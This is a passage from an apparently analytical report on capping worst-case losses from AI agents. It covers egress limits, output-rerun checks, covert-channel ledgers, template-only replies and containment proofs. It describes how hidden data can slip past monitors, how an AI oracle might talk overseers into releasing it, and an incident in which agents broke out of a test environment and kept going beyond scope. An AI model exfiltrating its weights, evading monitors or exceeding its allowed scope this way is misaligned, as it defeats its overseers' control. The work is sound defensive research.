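The period over which losses are counted also has to extend to the agent's last effect, which may come well after someone stops the agent. A credential may already have produced other credentials or started a job that never checks the original again, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026). *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a queued worker that wakes after someone has cancelled its task. It proposes checking, before every action, that no permission in the chain leading to that worker has been revoked.

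Noticing the problem may take longest. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. The survey covered insider incidents in general, not takeovers of AI agents, and some incidents would take longer than the average. But if the shop took 67 days, the incident could span 68 calendar days, and the agent could pay out $340,000 in refunds and leak 34,000 records, worth $6.8 million.

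An automatic stop can be much faster. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a bound for a system that halts an agent after counting a set number of unauthorised actions. If the limit is five and the system checks the count after every action, at most five unauthorised actions get through. If it checks only after every ten actions, at most 14 do. The proof covers only actions that the system recognises as unauthorised, so it would not cover a fraudulent $150 refund that looked exactly like an honest one.

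A careful attacker might therefore steal for months without setting off any alarm. The shop's 72-hour figure is valid only if staff would notice every kind of theft by the end of the weekend, which is a strong assumption. A yearly cap makes the loss bound less dependent on that assumption. If the cap is $200,000, the agent can't refund more than that in any one year, even if nobody ever notices the theft. The cap has to be high enough to cover the year's honest refunds.

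### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but the case shows how much fast software can lose without a working limit on its total exposure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

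Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still had a function that Knight no longer used. The new orders activated it. The function had once relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders. It generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

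None of Knight's limits stopped the router. Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block new orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If the router had checked an up-to-date total before each order and stopped at $2 million, the loss would have been a tiny fraction of $460 million.

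The halting time was 45 minutes even though staff were at work and could see the positions growing. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well and turned one server's fault into a common-cause failure.

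Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Multiplying the cost of one stray order on a quiet day by 4 million could therefore have underestimated the loss. For this reason, c in the formula has to be the highest cost per action at any volume the limits allow.

### The SEC's market access rule

A rule against this kind of failure, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), was already in force. It requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the firm itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. Brokers must also have controls to reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders of the wrong size or price, both individually and over short periods. The broker must keep the financial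 controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule.

The rule leaves the dollar amounts to each broker. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) advises brokers to be ready to show why they chose a threshold and how it limits their exposure, and says that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. These requirements would suit a firm running many agents, but they are weaker than a worst-case bound. The rule requires only that controls be "reasonably designed" to limit exposure, and a cap on the value of orders doesn't always cap losses. For example, a firm that sells borrowed shares can lose more than the sale price if the price rises before it buys them back.

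Brokers still make some of the same mistakes. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms rely on several stand-alone controls without considering the total. Others raise a limit for the day without making sure it returns to its old value. If the refund shop raised its daily cap to $15,000 for a holiday sale and forgot to lower it, the agent's 72-hour refund loss would rise from $20,000 to $60,000.

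## Limiting how much information can leave

Leaked customer records account for $400,000 of the $420,000 subtotal in the refund agent's estimated loss. The shop limits that loss by capping how many records the agent can open. An egress limit instead caps how much data of any kind can leave a system in a given time, so the enforcer only has to count bytes.

Egress limits are especially well suited to protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that a thief who has the weights can run the model on other computers, free of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, while an answer to a customer takes only a few thousand bytes. A developer can therefore let answers out and still make stealing the weights slow, even if an attacker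 controls every server behind the limit. The same is true if the model itself tries to copy its weights elsewhere.

### The minimum time for a theft

Let S be the number of bytes a thief needs and R the number of bytes per day the thief can use. Then

minimum time = S / R

If the model is 1 TB and the limit is 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, the theft takes at least 1,000 / 100 = 10 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance and customers get nothing. Somebody would probably notice that, and a thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to stay hidden would need 100 days.

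| Egress limit per day | Time to take 1 TB using all of it | Time using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 100 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 2.7 years |

The middle column is the worst case, because a bound can't rely on the thief being cautious. The theft fails if the minimum time is longer than the halting time. With a halting time of 72 hours, the limit for a 1 TB model has to be below 333 GB a day.

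As with refunds, the limit should cover any 24-hour period, so that a thief can't use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. It must also cover all copies of the weights together. If ten data centres each have their own limit of 100 GB a day, a thief with access to all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

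Compressing the weights shortens the time, so S should be the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

### From a blog post to a draft standard

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in a 2024 post, "Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits". A later post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, illustrates it with a processor whose only outgoing connection is a wire that can carry 100 GB a day. Even someone with full control of the processor can't steal data faster than that.

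Anthropic adopted egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being detected. Work on the controls had already made unusual transfers easier to spot, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

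*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes using hardware to limit how much data can leave. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies, and it aims to stop state attackers who might spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Model weights would stay in isolated enclaves, and the limit would hold even if nobody detected the theft. Transfers above the limit would have to leave on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

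Such a limiter comes close to Anderson's requirement that an enforcer be small enough to check completely. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire of limited capacity. But it limits only the data that passes through it. Data could still leave through a second network connection or on a disk that an employee carries out.

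### Why the limit can't be very low

An egress limit has to be high enough to let answers reach customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB, so an egress limit alone would delay theft of the weights by only about a day.

The estimate of OpenAI's traffic seems to contain an arithmetic error. It starts from about 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and converts them to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, but the result should be 2 TB. With that corrected, the remaining steps give about 4 TB a day for OpenAI, enough to copy out a 1 TB model in six hours. A commenter on the post put both the daily output of one data centre and the size of a model at 1–10 TB, so the minimum time to copy out a model would range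 from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

Sending an answer one token at a time can make the traffic much larger, because each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). If the limit counted the wrappers, it might have to be 100 times higher, so it makes sense to add them after the text has passed the limiter.

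### Compressing the answers

Developers can lower the limit by compressing answers before the limit applies and decompressing them afterward. Language models can compress text well because they predict it well. If the sender and receiver run the same small model, and that model gives the next token a probability p, sending the token takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits.

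The post reports results from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The times below assume a 1 TB model and 1 TB of uncompressed text a day.

| Method | Kind of text | Compressed size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary compression program | Wikipedia and similar | 33% | 3 days |
| Small language model | Chatbot conversations | 18% | 5.6 days |
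| Small language model adapted to the topic | Chatbot conversations | 9% | 11 days |
| Large model first shortens its own answer | Maths and coding problems | 3% | 33 days |
| Large model answers ten yes/no questions | Maths, science and coding problems | 0.4% or less | 250 days or more |

The post uses a more cautious estimate of 20 days for the shortened answers. In the last method, a small model outside the limit drafts an answer, then improves it by asking the large model ten yes/no questions. Only the ten answers have to cross the limit, at one bit each, because the large model can work out what the small one would ask. On easier tests, this fixed 23–72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, compared with 7–38% on harder tests. The method isn't reliable enough for customers yet, and whenever it fails, the full answer has to cross the limit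 instead.

If customers' text compresses poorly one day, their answers arrive late, but the bound still holds and the weights are no easier to steal.

### Checking answers against a rerun

A thief who controls the servers can hide stolen data in answers that look normal, for example in the choice between two equally suitable words. Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this by running the model again. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process the whole text at once.

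The match isn't perfect, since computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could honestly have come out in more than one way. Hidden data has to fit into those differences. If the checker would accept any of Nₜ different tokens at position t, the whole answer can hide at most

log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + log₂ N₃ + … bits

An agent can hide no data at an output position where only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit where two are. This limit applies to any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens.

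For one model with 30 billion parameters, this left a thief less than 0.5% of the capacity of unchecked text. At 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. It's unclear how many false alarms this would cause, because the paper gives the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For 500-token answers, that means either five false flags per answer or one per 20 answers.

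Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits. The first and most general holds even if the thief's outside accomplice knows the seed. The other two apply when the accomplice doesn't know it. Under the second limit, if a share p of positions have q acceptable tokens, the thief can send only slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token, or about 0.02 bits when p = 0.02 and q = 2. This limit assumes that the thief has little time to search for answers with unusually many choices. The third limit replaces that assumption with a requirement that the server commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next.

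All of this depends on several assumptions about the surroundings:

- The checking server runs the right code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- A log records every answer exactly as it left.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't influence the random numbers.
- No other channel is open, such as the timing of messages.

The 2% figure also comes from ordinary prompts. A worst-case bound needs the figure for prompts an attacker has chosen, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much higher that could be.

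Even if every assumption holds, the 200-day figure applies only to a thief who wants to avoid detection. A thief who doesn't care about being detected can use the full egress limit until somebody reacts, and may finish in a day. The developer can count the 200 days toward a worst-case bound only if every answer is held until it passes the check. Otherwise the check helps only by shortening the halting time.

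### Three days for a very large cluster

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues applied the 0.5% figure to a much larger system. They were designing equipment to verify international agreements on AI, so they had to assume that a data centre's owner might be the one smuggling data out. An unchecked token can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is roughly 0.1 bits. A cluster of 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would then leak

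200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

or about 432 GB a day. That is enough to take a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. The calculation assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.

Most of the gap between 2.3 and 200 days is due to traffic. At 2 bytes per token, this cluster would produce about 69 TB of text a day, compared with 1 TB in the earlier calculation. So a developer can't quote a minimum time for output checking without also stating how much text the system produces.

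Cankaya and colleagues' main remedy is to remove the honest differences, so that a rerun must match exactly. They point to software from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in April 2026, that makes a large model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If the software works as described, the 0.1 bits could fall close to zero.

Until then, checkers have to tell hidden data from rounding noise. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. Their monitor caught every simulated attack by a less informed attacker, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An alarm based on the earlier method's token ratings missed those attacks and went off for nearly all honest traffic. But some better-informed attackers, leaking a few hundredths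 of a bit per token, escaped the new monitor for all 250 answers in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can slow weight theft but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

### The confinement problem

Long before language models, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem of stopping a program from passing on data it has been given. He called it the confinement problem. It includes covert channels, which are channels that nobody meant for communication. A program might signal through the length of its messages, the pauses between them or the order of items in a list. An allowlist doesn't block these signals, because every message goes to an approved address.

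Engineers measure a covert channel by its capacity, the number of bits it can reliably carry per use. Let X be the bit that the sender hides and Y the bit that the receiver reads. The information that gets through is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum covers every combination of x and y. The capacity is the largest value the sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each bit. If the receiver always reads the bit correctly, the capacity is 1 bit. If noise flips the bit 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. If noise flips it half the time, the receiver learns nothing and the capacity is zero. A defender can therefore weaken a channel without finding the hidden message, for example by sending all messages at fixed intervals so that the pauses carry no information.

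### A running ledger for agents

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this to agents that send messages. The monitor first removes places to hide data, such as invisible characters and unusual spacing. It then keeps a ledger for each destination, with a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. The more data a suspicious message could be hiding, the more of the budget it uses. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination.

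If the budget holds at most b bits and refills at r bits an hour, at most b + r × T bits can leak to one destination in T hours. Suppose the refund shop used such a ledger with b = 1,000 and r = 100. Suppose also that other checks stopped the agent from quoting records openly, and that the ledger never underestimated how much information an email was hiding. Over the 72-hour weekend, one destination could receive up to 8,200 bits, or about 1,000 bytes, which is roughly five customer records of 200 bytes each.

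But the agent can write to any address. If it sent its 1,200 emails to 1,200 different addresses, each address would have its own budget of 1,000 bits, and the emails could carry 150,000 bytes in total, or 750 records. At $200 a record, the possible loss would be $150,000 instead of $1,000. The shop would need one ledger for all destinations, just as 40 copies of the agent need a shared refund cap.

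The ledger is also only as accurate as its estimates. Metere, who works for the company that developed the monitor, tested it against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound. With every protection on, none of the text methods got any data through. With the default settings, which avoid disrupting normal messages, hiding data in word choice or spacing worked completely, although the monitor flagged every attempt. These tests don't cover methods that nobody has thought of.

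The shop could get a firmer bound by counting the different messages the agent can send. If the agent could choose only among 64 prepared replies, each choice would carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and 1,200 emails could carry at most 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The shop would also have to fix who receives the replies and when, because those choices can carry information too. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

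### Secrets of a few bytes

Limiting how many bytes can leave helps protect model weights because a thief needs so many bytes to copy them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect output checking, a cluster of 200,000 processors could leak about 1,200 bits a day through answers cut off at chosen points and blamed on faulty hardware. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 17 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about five hours.

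Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of a model needs only the key to open it. The amount of data left to steal, S in the formula, then falls from a terabyte to 32 bytes. The developer therefore has to protect the backups as well and keep their keys off the servers that answer customers.

The refund agent never sees its own passwords, but customers sometimes put theirs in emails. A 12-character password takes 12 bytes, so any limit that lets the agent write a one-sentence reply also lets it leak the password. The harm such a short message can do depends little on its length.

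## Harms with no finite bound

The refund agent's emails still have no assigned worst-case loss. Limiting their number or length doesn't provide one, because a single sentence can lead a reader to do something that causes a far larger loss than anything the agent is allowed to do. Before trying to assign a worst-case loss to an output, an analyst can test whether this is possible by asking whether the loss it can cause has a maximum and whether the deployer controls what determines that maximum.

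A refund passes this test because it can cost at most $200 and the shop sets that limit through its enforcer. An invoice emailed to another company's clerk fails it, even if the clerk can't pay more than $10,000, because the other company can raise the clerk's limit without telling the shop.

| Output | Largest loss | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | $200 | The shop |
| Invoice sent to another company | Whatever its clerk can pay | The other company |
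| Free-text email | None that anyone can state | The reader |
| Published code or design | None that anyone can state | Whoever uses it |
| Leaked customer record | None that anyone can state | Whoever obtains it |

For practical purposes, a harm has no finite bound if the deployer can't justify any limit on the loss smaller than all the money in the world. Every financial loss is trivially limited to that amount, but no deployer could accept a loss that large.

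Li and Zhao distinguish a defamatory sentence or a leaked secret from an account deletion because the harm lies in the text itself, whatever system surrounds it. An enforcer can check a deletion against a list of permissions, but it has nothing comparable to check a sentence against.

### Words that people act on

An agent's messages can lead to anything their reader has the power to do. If the refund agent tricks the shop's buyer into paying an $80,000 invoice to an attacker, the agent's own $200 limit doesn't prevent the loss. The shop can bound this loss by limiting what the buyer can pay without a second signature, but the agent can write to any address, and the shop can't limit what customers and strangers do.

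Bad advice can do harm far greater than the value of the product it concerns. If the shop sells cleaning products and the agent tells a customer that bleach is safe to mix with an acidic descaler, the customer could release chlorine gas and injure everyone in the house. The agent could also make open-ended commitments, such as promising a trader 10,000 coffee machines at a dollar each. A court might refuse to enforce such an absurd promise, but the shop would learn where the limit lies only after the court decided it.

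Even a prediction can do harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that a system with enough freedom in how it phrases an answer may make it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If an agent tells a supplier's customers that the supplier is about to go bankrupt, they may cancel their orders and cause the bankruptcy.

An agent could also persuade people to remove the limits placed on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an AI that can only answer questions, and suggests that it might use blackmail, bribery or feigned benevolence to get people to release it. The paper mentions informal games in which one person played the AI and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. A few games between people are weak evidence about AI, but they are a reason not to assume that supervisors will always refuse.

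### Code, designs and secrets

Halting an agent doesn't stop the code it has already released from running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated loss of $1.7 billion. If a coding agent had written that update, cutting off its access an hour later wouldn't have prevented the loss. Releasing the update was one action, so a limit on the number of actions wouldn't have helped either. A company can send an update to a few customers first, which limits the damage while the trial lasts, but it loses that control once other people copy the code into their own products.

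A design can become dangerous because the world changes, so there is no date after which the deployer can stop counting the harm from it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. Everything known at the time suggests that the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge may now help someone cause harm.

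Disclosure has the same problem. A customer can change a leaked password but not a leaked medical history, and everyone who obtains a copy can make more. The refund agent's limits cap the number of records at 2,000 over the weekend, but the price of $200 per record is only an assumption. One of those records may contain the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. A law or a contract may cap what the shop must pay, but if the ceiling includes the customers' own losses, the shop can exclude the worst cases only by keeping such records where the agent can't read them.

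### When the average loss may be infinite

Some losses to third parties may have no expected value, so a firm that can't find a worst case for them may not be able to use expected loss instead.

The standard illustration is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ / x)^α, for x ≥ θ

Here θ is the smallest loss covered, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is αθ / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. With α = 0.74, for example, losses ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 1.8 times as much to the average as the step before, so the total grows without limit.

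Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend using such models even though money is finite, because the models often fit the data better. An analyst can force a finite average by capping the largest loss, but Chen and Wang warn that the result may be misleading. The table shows why for incidents that cost at least $1 million, with any loss above the cap counted as equal to the cap.

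| Cap on the largest loss | Average loss if α = 1.5 | Average loss if α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $20 million |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 million | $137 million |
| None | $3.0 million | Infinite |

The cap hardly matters with the higher exponent, but the analyst's choice of cap largely determines the answer with the lower one. Collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence, because the average of the observed losses doesn't converge.

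Several studies put cyber losses in the infinite range. Chen and Wang cite work that found exponents of 0.6 to 0.7. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports about 0.7 for losses of personal identity data across businesses, schools, government bodies and medical institutions. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues found typical exponents below 0.5 in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021). Of the more than 132,000 incidents they took from a commercial database, only 3,792 had both a known loss and enough detail about the company. For malicious data breaches, the mean loss was $24.9 million and the median $0.53 million.

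Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using more than 200,000 complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a police force that mainly covers rural areas and the outskirts of cities, they found that losses had a finite mean, which they consider necessary for insurance. Both results could be right because the samples are so different. People and small firms report modest losses to the Gendarmerie, while the commercial database draws on news reports and regulators' files, where large losses are more likely to appear.

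Henderson and colleagues looked at incidents that hit several organisations at once, which are closest to what a widely used agent might cause. They used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The number of victims followed a Pareto-like curve with a tail exponent of 0.74. Assuming that the largest event cost $2 billion, they extrapolated to bigger ones:

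| Loss of at least | Expected once every | Size × yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

The last column keeps rising, as expected if the mean is infinite. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless find the result reassuring, because five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion and the insurance market bore them. They add that people react as an attack spreads. During NotPetya, for instance, companies it hadn't reached switched off their computers.

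The 206-year figure is very uncertain, because refitting the curve to random resamples of the data gave estimates with a standard deviation of 621 years. Curves with a finite mean fitted the data about as well. The data are counts of victims, so the exponent for dollar losses could be different.

The dispute matters to a deployer only if the agent can cause harm that spreads. The refund agent might do so by sending a large supplier a malicious link from the shop's trusted address. The shop then couldn't justify an estimate of its average loss. It couldn't set a worst-case bound either, because a Pareto distribution has no maximum, even when its mean is finite.

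### An agent that can defeat its enforcer

All the finite figures for the refund agent assume that it can't break the software that limits it. By 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption for the most capable models. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". An outside attacker who controls such a model can use the same skills.

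So a deployer should state each figure with the condition it depends on, and work out what would limit the loss if that condition failed. Suppose the shop pays refunds from a separate bank account, which its software tops up to $5,000 each morning from a main account holding $600,000.

| What the agent defeats | What still limits refunds | Loss over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The enforcer's daily cap | $20,000 |
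| The enforcer | The balance of the refund account | $20,000 |
| The enforcer and the top-up software | The balance of the main account | $600,000 |
| The bank's software as well | Nothing the shop controls | No finite bound |

The second layer helps only if the skill that defeats the enforcer doesn't also defeat the bank, so two programs with the same flaw count as one layer. Limits that don't depend on software are firmer, such as a computer with no network connection or money the shop keeps at another bank that none of its systems can access.

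### Replacing free text with a list

An agent that can't write freely is much easier to bound. If the enforcer lets through only k bits, the agent can send at most 2^k different messages. With k = 3 there are eight, and a person can read them all in a few minutes. An email of 100 bytes has 800 bits, and the number of possible emails of that length has 241 digits, so nobody can check them all. When somebody has checked every message on a list M, the worst single message costs

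max L(m), over every m in M

where L(m) is the largest loss that message m can cause, whoever receives it and whenever it arrives.

The shop could apply this by giving the agent ten approved email templates in place of free text. For each customer's email, the agent picks a template or sends no reply. The shop's software fills in the name and order number, sends the reply at a fixed time to the address on the order, and passes the agent at most 300 emails a day. One template confirms a refund, and picking it also triggers the payment. The software takes the amount from the order, because an agent that chose the amount could hide data in the cents. Another template offers a $10 voucher as an apology. The other eight give standard information or ask for something, such as a photograph of the damage, and the shop words them so that sending the wrong one costs at most $10 to put right.

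The shop also has to check templates in combination. "Please send the item back" and "We cannot refund this order" are each harmless alone, but a customer who receives them in that sequence loses both the item and the money. The software can block that pair. Ten templates make only 100 ordered pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon, but 1,000 sequences of three.

An attacker could still read some data from the agent's choices, as with the 64 prepared replies. The agent has 11 options for each email, counting silence, so 1,200 emails carry at most 1,200 × log₂ 11, or about 4,150 bits, which is 519 bytes. If the shop assumes that a fragment of a record must be at least 8 bytes long to do harm, and prices each fragment at the full $200, the 64 fragments that fit would cost $12,800.

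| Loss over the weekend | Free text | Ten templates |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Leaked customer data | $400,000 | $12,800 |
| Other harm from emails | No finite bound | $12,000 |
| Total | No finite bound | $44,800 |

The shop now has a total to compare with its ceiling. That total still depends on the price of a leaked record and on the software filling in the templates correctly.

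A restriction of this kind can also go inside an agent, to protect it from instructions planted by strangers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. One reads untrusted text but can't act, and it can pass the other only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's shopping agent, the reading model turns each product review into two whole numbers, one of which rates how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to 10. This conversion removes any instruction hidden in a review. The success rate of such attacks fell to zero in all three applications tested.

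A dishonest review can still earn a 10, and Jacob and colleagues leave such deception out of scope. Numbers can also carry hidden messages if they are long or numerous enough. Jacob and colleagues keep lists of values short for this reason, and a deployer who wants a bound should also limit the range of each number. The design adds no restrictions on the model that acts, so it doesn't limit the loss if that model has harmful aims of its own.

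### The low-bandwidth oracle

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke applied the same idea to much more capable systems. They define an oracle as an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that could write anything would give that answer. A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe, so the dangerous answer isn't available to it.

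Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest drawing up the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That is a weak basis for a bound, since even a one-bit answer can do great harm if the question is "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" Someone has to check each answer together with the question and what people will do after reading it.

Such an oracle can still be useful. People could ask which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week, and reward the oracle according to the rank r of the company it picks:

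reward = (32 − r) / 31

The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The answer is only five bits long, but a good one could be worth a great deal. People could also ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund both that project and a randomly chosen one, and compare the results.

The method suits questions whose right answer doesn't change when people hear it. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the published prediction, so a company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle that can influence results in this way may choose the outcome as well as predict it. For questions whose answers can be influenced this way, they propose a different oracle, which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer.

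Repeated questions weaken the protection that short answers give. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle can also build a dangerous message over time. At five bits per answer, it could send 1,000 bits in 200 answers.

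Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, and making the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it would have no reason to plan a sequence. But a worst-case bound can't rely on this remedy, because it can't assume anything about the oracle's aims. The bound can depend only on the list of allowed answers and the number of answers given. Two answers from a list of 32 make 1,024 possible sequences and four make more than a million, so the deployer has to cap how many answers anyone can read together. Alternatively, software could carry out one of 32 approved actions after each answer without showing the answer to anyone, though someone would still have to check how the actions combine.

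### The proof that containment is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no method can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. It defines containment using two procedures. Harm(R, D) determines whether running a program R on input D would harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the program if it would and otherwise lets it run.

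Their proof, like Harrison and colleagues' proof about access rights, relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops on I. Suppose the procedure Harm existed.

1. Take any program T and input I, and run T in isolation so that it can't harm anyone.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that is certain to harm people.
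3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it never gets that far.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.

No algorithm can do that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and take at least one harmful action.

The proof is sound, but it concerns control, which is much harder than bounding a loss because it requires blocking everything harmful while allowing everything harmless. An enforcer that only bounds losses can refuse harmless actions. The shop's enforcer rejects a $201 refund to an honest customer without working out whether the payment would hurt anyone. It only checks whether each message is one of the ten templates, which takes a fraction of a second however complicated the computation behind the message was. If that computation never ends,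 the agent sends nothing. If the checks on the templates were sound, the harmful action that the proof relies on either isn't on the list or the loss it causes is already included in the bound.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes a related objection. Like Harrison and colleagues' theorem, the result it responds to still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This helps less with today's coding agents, whose main job is to write and run programs, but a deployer can still limit what those programs can access.

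Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a construction that works for any program guaranteed to stop. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable, so every output released satisfies the judge. A judge that recognises harm in general is hard to write, but one that recognises ten templates is trivial. Melo and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail when the program runs in a loop, as an agent does, because the judge checks outputs only one at a time and the loop may never end. They suggest a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps. The shop's daily email limit has a similar effect, and its rule against certain pairs covers outputs that are harmful only in combination.

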